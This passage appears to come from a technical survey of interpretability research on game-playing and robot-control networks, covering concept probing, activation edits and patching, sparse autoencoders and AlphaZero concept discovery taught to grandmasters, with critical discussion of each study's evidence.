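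Their algorithm searches a list of candidate concepts for the set that leaves the smallest differences undetected. They tested it on three video games, a pole-balancing task and a simulation of insulin dosing, and let it keep a quarter of the candidates each time. When the agent received correct concept values, the algorithm beat random selection and two simpler methods in four of the five tasks, by 5% to 159% over the best of them. It did poorly in Pong. On a standard set of bird pictures, it chose the same 112 concepts out of 312 that people had picked by hand. But choosing the concepts that varied most gave the same 112, so we can learn little from this result about the value of decision relevance.

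The method still chooses from a list that people or a language model wrote, so it can't add a concept that isn't on it. But it could improve a probing study. Researchers could use the agent's value estimates to check that the human concepts on their list separate states that call for different moves and that the foils mostly don't.

### Why researchers still ask about human concepts

McGrath and colleagues began with human concepts for a practical reason. If an agent's representations had nothing in common with human ideas, people would struggle to understand any faithful explanation of its decisions, and further study would probably achieve little. They therefore wanted to find out first whether there was any correspondence at all. An explanation in terms of king safety is more useful to a chess player than a list of 16,384 numbers.

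Familiar words don't guarantee a good explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations of their scene classifier on 125 people. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in a picture when explanations used 8 concepts, but only 57% when they used 32. They correctly predicted the classifier's answer 65% of the time with 8 concepts and 60% of the time with example pictures, a small gap given how much participants varied. The concepts were also often harder for a model to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" was easier to predict than "toilet" or "shower", for example, which makes it doubtful that the classifier recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet.

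A failed test for a human concept can also be informative. In the example with 100 concepts, the test fails 1.5 of the 30 concepts that are in the agent and 42 of the 70 that aren't, so about 97% of the failures are correct, compared with half of the passes. Failures are this reliable only if the labels suit how the agent encodes the concepts. If poor labels lowered the pass rate for concepts in the agent from 95% to 60%, only 78% of the failures would be correct. The failure of the "black" and "white" labels for Othello-GPT would be one of the incorrect failures, but it was still useful because it gave researchers a reason to look for the labels that worked.

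## Testing whether the agent uses the concept

Suppose a probe for king safety has fair labels, beats the foils, and fails on an untrained network. Passing these earlier checks shows only that researchers can read king safety from the activations. To learn whether the agent's later layers use it, researchers have to watch what the agent does, either in positions that call for the concept or after they deliberately change the activations.

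### Why decodable information may be idle

Training changes a network only where a change reduces the loss, so harmless information can stay in the activations indefinitely. In AlphaZero, this information passes from layer to layer unless a later layer overwrites it.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. These are not reinforcement learning agents, because developers build them by training a model that already handles images and text to imitate recorded demonstrations. In every model that takes instructions, a linear probe could identify the type of instruction given (correct, empty, negated and so on) with over 99% accuracy. Yet on one set of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with an empty instruction, compared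 with 100% with the correct one. On another set, where the scene left several goals open, an empty instruction cut its success from 98% to 12%. A model can depend on the same information in some situations and barely need it in others, so a test for use has to include situations where the information matters.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) separated the features of a language model that raise a probe's score from those that raise the probability of the next token. For toxicity, removing the features that mattered only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the token. Removing the features that mattered only to the token changed it every time and hardly affected the score. Part of this result follows from the method, because they had already sorted the features by whether they mattered more to the score or to the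 token. When they removed the features that mattered to both, the score fell by 66.0 and the token changed in 38% of cases, so the model's information about toxicity had some effect on its output.

### Positions that call for the concept

In a behavioural test, researchers build positions in which a player with the concept would choose well and a player without it would probably choose badly. They then let the agent play, without reading or changing its activations.

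In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues paired such tests with probes of an AlphaZero agent that played Hex on a 9 by 9 board. Hex players take turns filling cells to connect their own pair of opposite edges. The researchers examined 21 checkpoints of the agent. Seven of their nine concepts are patterns, such as the bridge, that determine whether stones can connect to each other or to an edge. The other two are dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which one player can make dead.

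Each concept has 100 test boards. On the bridge boards, the pattern is placed at random and joined to both of Black's edges, and White has a chain that would win if Black answered wrongly. White then plays into one of the bridge's two gaps, and Black has to fill the other. For dead and captured cells, the agent plays on against itself and fails the test if it ever fills one.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, still making pointless moves in 25% of the tests. The probes for dead and captured cells also did worse than the others. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move that leaves the result unchanged. Human players find dead cells worth learning about, but an agent whose reward depends only on winning may not need the concept.

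For each concept, the researchers compared when behavioural test scores and probe accuracy first rose 5% above their starting levels, and the behavioural scores did so at an earlier checkpoint. The full agent, which uses search, also began to pass the tests before the policy network did. They conclude that the search discovers the concepts, and that the network learns them as it is trained to match its policy output to the search.

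This fits the way AlphaZero learns, but "discovers" may be too strong for what the search does. In the bridge test, Black's correct reply completes the winning chain, so a search that looks one move ahead finds it without any concept of a bridge. The larger patterns take more moves, but a search can calculate those too. The tests that the policy network later passes on its own are better evidence that the agent has the concept. The order of events also depends on the measure, since a 5% rise in tests passed doesn't necessarily reflect as much learning as a 5% rise in probe accuracy.

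Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could pass all the connection tests by following one general rule, to interrupt any chain that is about to win. They acknowledge too that they didn't check whether the agent makes mistakes on the same boards where its network fails to recognise the concept. A behavioural test and a probe can succeed because of different parts of the network, so researchers need to change the activations to show that the two results are connected.

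### Removing a concept direction

The most direct change is to delete what the probe reads. Let w be the weights of a linear probe and x the activations for some state. Write w·x for the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and |w|² for the sum of the squared weights. The edited activations are

x′ = x − (w·x / |w|²) w

This projection removes the part of x that lies along the concept direction and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every state, so its output is always the constant b. Researchers then run the rest of the network on x′ and check whether the agent plays differently. This method is called amnesic probing.

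With the bishop-pair probe from the start, g(x) = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, state A's activations change from (3, 1) to (2, 2), and state B's from (5, 3) to (4, 4). The new activations match those of C and D, the two training states without the bishop pair, so the later layers now receive the same input for A as for C, and for B as for D. If the agent's evaluation of A changes, those layers were using the difference between x₁ and x₂.

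Because b is 0 in this example, the edit erases the concept and also makes every state look like one without the bishop pair. To make the concept unknown instead of false, researchers can set the weighted sum to its average of 0.5, which moves both A and C to (2.5, 1.5).

In a layer with thousands of activations, a single projection is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the concept along another direction. Researchers therefore train a new probe on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and continue until new probes do no better than chance on held-out states. If the rows of a matrix W are the directions found this way, the complete edit is

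x′ = x − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wx

Each round removes one dimension from the layer. After 50 rounds, the agent may play worse regardless of what those dimensions encoded, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing 50 other directions. Random directions are the usual control, but directions from probes for foil concepts are a stricter one because they come from the same procedure.

Grant and colleagues removed probe directions from a vision-language-action model and let the robot attempt its tasks. Their probes had predicted each component of the arm's movement with an r² of 0.97 to 0.98. After the removal, r² was about 0, as the method guarantees, and the attempts failed. They conclude that the network relies on information in these directions. This is plausible, but we learn little about concepts from it, since almost any controller would fail without information about the movement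 it is about to make. For this test they also report no success rate and no comparison with random directions.

Grant and colleagues used a different test for features that were more conceptual, such as "open" or "bowl". They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe a layer's activations as a small number of active features, and switched off single features. In one comparison, switching off a feature associated with a concept left the success rate at 93%, while switching off one associated with the arm's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points. Across the five models, between 28% and 92% of the single-feature removals had no effect. They interpret this as a sign that the models spread a concept redundantly over several features. If so, we can't infer from a removal without effect that the network doesn't use the concept, because it may use the other features that represent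 it.

### Rewriting the plan of a Sokoban agent

Researchers can also write a new value for a concept into the activations, instead of deleting the concept, and predict what the agent will do. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent has no search and no simulator of the game. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before every move.

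Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can fill them in just by looking at the board. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes to train the probes and another 1,000 to test them.

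The smaller probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question, so they had 160 weights for the five possible answers. The larger probes also used the activations at the eight surrounding squares and had 1,440 weights. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, the researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which counts all five answers equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the raw board. The larger probes did barely better than the smaller ones, so the agent seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

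The researchers then added the probe's weights for an answer k to the 32 activations g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each figure below is an average over five probes, with the result for random vectors of similar length in brackets:

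| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| The path of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations, so they amount to fewer than 200 independent tests. The random vectors also did surprisingly well. Their success rates for the agent's path had standard deviations above 30 points, so some of them must have diverted the agent quite often. Perhaps any strange activity on the short route discourages the agent from using it, which leaves only the long one. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

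The success rates alone don't establish what "never" means to the agent, because it would take the same detour if the edit made the short route look walled off. Other results support the claim that the agent is planning. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave its memory 15 extra updates, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved with each update. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million moves of training, probe scores rose with the number of extra levels the agent could solve after such a pause. They also found evidence of planning in an agent with a different architecture and in one that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man.

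### Swapping activations in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero learned chess by self-play, as AlphaZero did. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether its policy network considers future moves when it plays without search. The network has 15 layers and stores a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. They used a version whose only input is the current position, so researchers can alter a position without inventing a history for it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used the same version.

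Their test positions were puzzles with one winning move. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500.

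Their main method is activation patching. They first choose a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that has a large effect on Leela's move but a small effect on the weaker network's. They run Leela on both positions, copy the activations for one square in one layer from the changed position's run into the original's, and let Leela finish its computation. They then measure how much this lowers the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move.

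In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the square they had changed and the square where the first move lands. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the largest effect among 61 squares.

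Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which the information travels. An attention head is a part of the network that passes information between squares, with a weight for every pair. In one head in layer 12, a single weight carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, far more than setting that head's other 4,095 weights to zero. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

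Jenner and colleagues' evidence applies to the kind of puzzle they selected. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

A later study shows that a network can use a concept and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied Leela's final move-selecting step to earlier layers to see which move the network would have chosen at each stage. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. When they repeated the 2024 tests on these puzzles, they could still decode the future move, and interfering with it still lowered the probability of the correct move, though by somewhat less.

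The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. When they altered the activations to weaken concepts such as king safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Because so many solutions were sacrifices, a general push towards aggressive moves might also have recovered many of them. The result is therefore better evidence for the override than for the role of these particular concepts. It also means that a network can use a concept to different degrees, since information about a future move can raise the probability of the right move without raising it enough for the network to play it.

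### How an edit can mislead

Removing a concept direction can also remove other information that the agent uses. In the earlier example, x₁ represented a knight outpost and x₂ a closed centre, and the probe for outposts learned the direction x₁ + x₂. Suppose the agent ignores outposts and computes its evaluation as tanh(x₂). For position A, with activations (1, 1), projecting out this direction gives (0, 0), and the evaluation falls from 0.76 to 0. It looks as if the agent was using outposts, but the evaluation fell only because the edit disturbed its information about the centre. Harding's requirement that an edit leave probes for other properties unchanged guards against this error. Retraining an agent with a concept withheld can mislead in the same way.

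An edit can also create activations that the agent never produces on its own. AlphaZero's activations are never negative, but subtracting a concept direction can easily make some of them negative. Copying activations from a real position avoids impossible values at individual squares, but the combination may still be one that no position produces, for example when an edit makes the pinned queen safe and changes nothing else.

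Grant and colleagues replaced the activations in two layers of a robot controller with activations recorded during a different task. In one of the layers, only 0.4% of the replacements fell within the range that covers 95% of ordinary activations, but the arm's movements still matched the other task in 99.6% of episodes. Random replacements of the same size were at least as unusual, yet the movements matched the other task in only 45.5% of episodes, where chance is 50%. Unusual activations alone therefore can't explain why the robot switched tasks. But the random replacements also cut success on the original task, from 95% to 30% in one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% in another, so a drop in performance after an edit is weak evidence that the agent was using the concept. A specific, predicted change in its behavior is much stronger evidence.

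Even a specific change can mislead. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping activations along one direction can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Here is a small network of the kind they describe. For an input x, its three units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. We take the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run with input 5 and write it into a run with input 1, leaving h₁ − h₂ and h₃ as they were:

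| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The network normally relies on h₃, which the swap doesn't touch. The swap still changes the output from 1 to 5 because it mixes h₁, which is active but doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which affects the output but is zero for every real input. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the network keeps its information about the input in h₁ + h₂. The size of the edit wouldn't expose the mistake, since the edit moves the activations only half as far as the natural difference between the two runs.

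Makelov and colleagues recommend two checks that expose the problem. The first is to drop the part of the direction that the later computation ignores and repeat the swap with what remains. Here that leaves h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. The second is to compare how much real examples vary along each part, and h₂ doesn't vary at all. A related test is to swap everything at the same place. Copying both h₁ and h₂ from the run with input 5 leaves the output at 1.

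The same thing happens in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a study by Makelov and colleagues in which swapping one direction in a language model lowered a measure of the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Swapping the whole component that contained the direction raised the measure by 8%. The paper also cites a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

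The Leela patches are less exposed to this problem than the Sokoban edits, because the patches copy all the activations of a square and don't depend on a learned direction. The Sokoban control doesn't rule the problem out, since a random vector would seldom line up with a dormant pathway that a trained probe happened to find.

### How far an intervention answers the charge of imposition

The probes learned the Sokoban directions from labels that researchers chose. Those labels determine only where each direction points, while the agent's response to a push along it depends on parameters the agent learned in training. If a probe had merely exploited its own flexibility or picked up information the agent does not use, a push along its direction should have no more effect than a push along other directions. When the agent instead changes its behaviour in the predicted way, and the checks for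 dormant pathways find none, imposition in this sense is no longer a good explanation.

Those other directions should also come from labels if they are to serve as controls. Almost any edit changes an agent's output a little, and a comparison direction that happens to correlate with winning may change it a lot. Grant and colleagues ran a control of this kind on a robot controller whose instruction they had replaced with filler words. When they added a single direction for a chosen task, the robot completed that task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with no edit, 6 with a random direction, and 2 with a direction computed the same way for a different task. The content of the direction clearly mattered, although a person had already put that content into the instruction.

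An intervention gives weaker evidence that the direction has the right label. If a direction labelled "outpost" really tracks closed centres, pushing along it may still make the agent appear to seek outposts. Researchers need to test positions where the two labels would lead to different predictions. In a position without knights, for instance, a small push along a true outpost direction should make little difference, while a push along a closed-centre direction could still change the agent's plans.

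An intervention can also succeed when the agent doesn't group features the way the researchers do. Suppose people define king safety as pawn cover plus distance from enemy pieces, and the agent uses both quantities but never adds them up. A push along the king-safety direction raises both, so the agent plays as though its king were safer, even though it has no single variable for king safety. To test the grouping, researchers would have to raise one quantity and lower the other by the same amount. An agent that uses only the sum would play as before, while one that uses the two quantities separately might play differently.

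## Finding concepts without human labels

All the probes described so far need a person to define a concept before the search begins. Researchers can also look for patterns in the activations first and ask afterwards what they mean. McGrath and colleagues tried this on AlphaZero as well. Without labels, nobody's opinion about king safety can influence the fit. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a pattern and work out what each one means.

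### Splitting activations into parts

McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes many lists of numbers as mixtures of a few basic lists, called factors. In each layer of AlphaZero, every square of the board has 256 activations, none of them negative. The method approximates the activations z of a square as

z ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_K f_K

Every square in every position uses the same factors f but has its own weights a. The computer fits both by minimising the total squared error over 10,000 positions, allowing no negative numbers in either. McGrath and colleagues used 36 factors per layer.

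Suppose that each square had three activations instead of 256, and that we allowed two factors, f₁ = (1, 0, 1) and f₂ = (0, 1, 1):

| Square | Activations | Weight of f₁ | Weight of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| B | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| C | (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 2 |

The fit is exact. If negative numbers were allowed, other pairs would fit just as well, such as (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). Ruling them out leaves f₁ and f₂ as the only solution, though their lengths can still vary. The solution is unique only because the data includes squares A and B, which each have just one active factor. If the data contained only C and a square with activations (2, 1, 3), those two lists could also serve as factors and fit exactly. We then couldn't determine from the activations which pair the network uses.

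McGrath and colleagues found these factors without human labels and interpreted them by drawing their weights on the board. Two factors showed diagonal moves, one for each player. In the first layer, these factors covered only moves of three squares or fewer, which fits the probing result that long-range attacks take several layers to compute. A factor in the third layer seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

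There were 720 factors to interpret, 36 in each of 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues described a few and put the rest online, but most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. This may be because they used the wrong number of factors, because the activations no longer line up with the squares of the board, or because the factors represent something too complex to recognise. In the journal version, they cite the interpretable factors as further evidence that the network encodes concepts people can understand. These factors show that some such patterns exist, but a few chosen examples aren't enough to tell how common they are. The later layers were the hardest to interpret, and they are also where we might expect to find concepts that people don't have.

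Researchers also need labels again to check an interpretation. McGrath and colleagues say that an interpretation of a factor is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. To test whether the third-layer factor counts the opponent's possible moves to a square, a researcher has to write a program that counts them, which is a concept function like the ones used for probing.

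Even without labels, researchers can confuse what an activation detects with something that only correlates with it. McGrath and colleagues measured how each activation varied with the pieces on the board across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation in the first layer, centred on e4, responded to a row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3. It also appeared to respond to rooks on a1 and a8, which it could not detect because a first-layer activation receives information only from neighbouring squares. This correlation arises because the row of pieces occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks are usually still in the corners.

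### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Grant and colleagues used on robot controllers, also find features without labels. They usually have more features than the layer has activations, but only a few are active at a time. Write x for the activations, f for the strengths of the features and x̂ for the reconstruction:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + b′

Each column of D is the direction of one feature in activation space. Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to minimise

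|x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active.

This second term builds in an assumption about concepts and can create features that the network doesn't use. Suppose x₁ is 1 when there is a knight outpost, x₂ is 1 when the centre is closed, and every feature direction has length 1. Two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstruct the activations exactly for every position. When both facts are true, each feature has a strength of 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A third feature along (0.71, 0.71), with a strength of 1.41, would reconstruct the same activations by itself for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training will therefore favour a separate feature for "outpost in a closed centre". The first feature will then be active only for outposts when the centre isn't closed, even if the agent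 stores outposts as a single fact and never combines them with the centre.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to judge autoencoders using board games, where people can specify at least some of the features they expect to find. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess network and another 500 on Li and colleagues' Othello network. Both networks are language models trained on written moves, which for the chess network came from 16 million human games, so neither can show what reinforcement learning discovers.

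One chess feature was active when the player to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. But many other features reflected superficial properties of the input, such as the presence of a particular symbol in the game record.

To score an autoencoder, Karvonen and colleagues wrote down a set of board properties and checked how well its features detected them. For chess, one set had 768 properties, one for each type and colour of piece on each square. A second set contained strategic properties such as pins, which they chose using their own knowledge of chess and McGrath and colleagues' study. Their coverage score finds the feature that best detects each property and averages the results:

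coverage = average over properties of (the best F1 score of any feature)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of a feature's detections that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it detects. Suppose a pin occurs in 1,000 positions and a feature is active in 800, of which 720 contain the pin. Precision is 0.9, recall is 0.72, and F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.72 / (0.9 + 0.72) = 0.8. A second measure is how well the whole board can be reconstructed using only features with a precision of at least 0.95. The feature in this example would count towards coverage but not reconstruction.

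Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. An autoencoder that found a useful chess idea unknown to people wouldn't score higher for it. Researchers who use these scores to choose the best of 500 autoencoders are selecting for human-looking features, so they can't then cite those features as an independent finding. Coverage also uses each property's best match among all the features, so some properties will match by chance. Scoring foil properties the same way would show how often this happens.

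Interpretable features can appear even when a network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random parameters. They used an automated procedure to describe features and test the descriptions, and the random networks scored similarly to trained ones. Text, like a chessboard, already contains many patterns that people can name, and a random network can preserve them. Autoencoders therefore need the same untrained-network control as probes.

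If autoencoders divide a network's activations into its own concepts, their features should make good inputs for a probe, particularly when labels are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Probes on autoencoder features beat standard probes on some data sets. But adding them to a selection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement, whether labels were few, unbalanced or noisy, or the test data differed from the training data. The features may still be right, because a standard probe can already combine the original activations in whatever way the labels require. But autoencoders are little help to a researcher with only 40 hand-labelled positions.

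### Concepts that separate good plans from bad ones

Matrix factorisation and autoencoders find patterns that reconstruct activations, whether or not those patterns affect play. Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's decisions instead. They wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked, and then teach people those ideas. They described the work in a 2023 preprint and a 2025 journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

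They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means that the concept helps to solve a task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, they require that another agent can learn and use the concept. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space that involves few activations, and acknowledge that this may overlook concepts encoded in other ways.

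For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rates lower. Let zₜ⁺ be a layer's activations at step t of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ those at the same step of an inferior line. The concept direction v is the solution to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

The concept should therefore be more present throughout the preferred line than in the inferior one. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality reverses. Schut and colleagues skip pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add inferior lines that branch off later, to narrow the possible directions. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a useful solution must also separate the two lines by some margin.

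Suppose that a layer has three activations, T is 3, and subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 0, 1), (2, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 0) at the three steps. If we require a margin of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The first activation is higher by 2 at every step, while the differences in the other two vary. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

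Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. Lines eight moves deep with a few branches give only a few dozen inequalities, while the layer has 16,384 activations. By the same reasoning as in Cover's theorem, a solution will almost always exist, even if we swap the preferred and inferior lines at random. The vector is interesting only if it also picks out good plans in other positions.

Schut and colleagues validated the optimisation on concepts with known labels, where each labelled position supplies an inequality. They report in the preprint that about ten examples were often enough for concepts about which pieces are on the board, so the method needs little data when a concept has a simple encoding. But piece concepts are an easy test because they are explicit in the input, and success with them is weak evidence that the method can isolate a plan no one has described.

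Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined this comparison of lines with an autoencoder and applied it to Leela Chess Zero. Each input joins the activations for the starting position to those for a later position, from either the preferred line or an inferior one. The autoencoder has two groups of features, c for what the lines have in common and d for what distinguishes them. Training adds the penalty

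Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ d⁺d⁻

where the plus and minus signs again mark the preferred and inferior lines. The first sum is zero if the common features are equally strong in both lines, and the second is zero if no distinguishing feature is active in both.

To check the features, Poupart trained a linear classifier to tell from them which kind of line a position came from. The distinguishing features gave an F1 score of 0.566 and the common features 0.537, compared with about 0.5 for guessing on balanced data. (By these scores the distinguishing features did better, although Poupart writes that the common features did.) The distinguishing features were trained for this purpose, so a score so close to guessing suggests that they capture little of what makes one plan better than another. Poupart also found that some common features worked like look-up tables for particular lines of play.

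Poupart describes two hand-picked features in detail. One seems to concern the safety of pieces and the other threats by rooks, both familiar chess ideas. A feature is easiest to describe when it resembles something the reader already knows, so choosing features for clarity brings back the bias towards human concepts that the method was meant to avoid. Poupart considered using another AI model to automate the interpretation, but warned that this would add a second black box and concluded that a person may have to stay involved.

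### Filtering for novelty and teachability

Schut and colleagues' optimisation produced many vectors, some of which represented known ideas or applied to only one position. They used several filters to remove these. First, to find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they took two versions of it that differed by 75 Elo points and kept positions from its games in which the two preferred different moves.

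Schut and colleagues then ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In layer 19, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. In a later layer that leads to the policy output, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs spanned nearly the same number of directions (728 and 730), so a greater variety of positions doesn't seem to explain the difference. They treat these counts as an informal estimate of the number of concepts and take them as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain some concepts that human games lack.

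A simpler explanation is that AlphaZero's network trained on AlphaZero's games, so it would naturally make finer distinctions among positions like those. Human games are also an imperfect record of human knowledge, because players know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

The novelty score of a vector v uses the same two sets of games. Schut and colleagues extracted the k most important directions from each set and measured how well a weighted sum of them could reconstruct v:

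novelty = (error with directions from human games) − (error with directions from AlphaZero's games)

Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and one direction from each set. If the human direction is (1, 0), the closest reconstruction is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.08. The novelty score is 0.56, so v fits AlphaZero's games much better. Schut and colleagues accepted a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried. But they had derived the vectors from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave those games an advantage. Fitting vectors to positions from human games by the same method would show how large that advantage is.

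The teachability filter tests whether a concept helps another network. Schut and colleagues searched for prototypes, which are positions where the inequalities for v also hold between the preferred and inferior lines. Their student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the others. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

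The students trained on prototypes learned faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions. This suggests that the prototypes were partly better teaching material, perhaps because the search rated one line clearly above the alternatives in each of them. The article says that a random vector would lead to no improvement. The most informative control would be a vector fitted with the preferred and inferior lines swapped at random, with its prototypes selected in the same way.

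This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Strict filtering is reasonable when the aim is to find a few ideas worth teaching. But readers can learn almost nothing about AlphaZero's knowledge in general from the remaining vectors, because the researchers selected them for being linear, late to develop, unlike human games and easy to teach.

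### The study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each person. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

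An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But their counts imply more uncertainty. If the changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative, the ordinary standard error across the concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be luck but is much weaker evidence.

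The larger problem is that the article describes no control group. Schut and colleagues mention that the second phase may have primed the grandmasters to look for complex and counterintuitive moves without teaching them any particular concept. They think this is less likely with players who already search for such moves routinely. Still, a player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions knows what kind of answer the researchers are looking for. According to the preprint, people had also filtered the puzzles by hand, so the grandmasters saw a selected sample of what the method produces.

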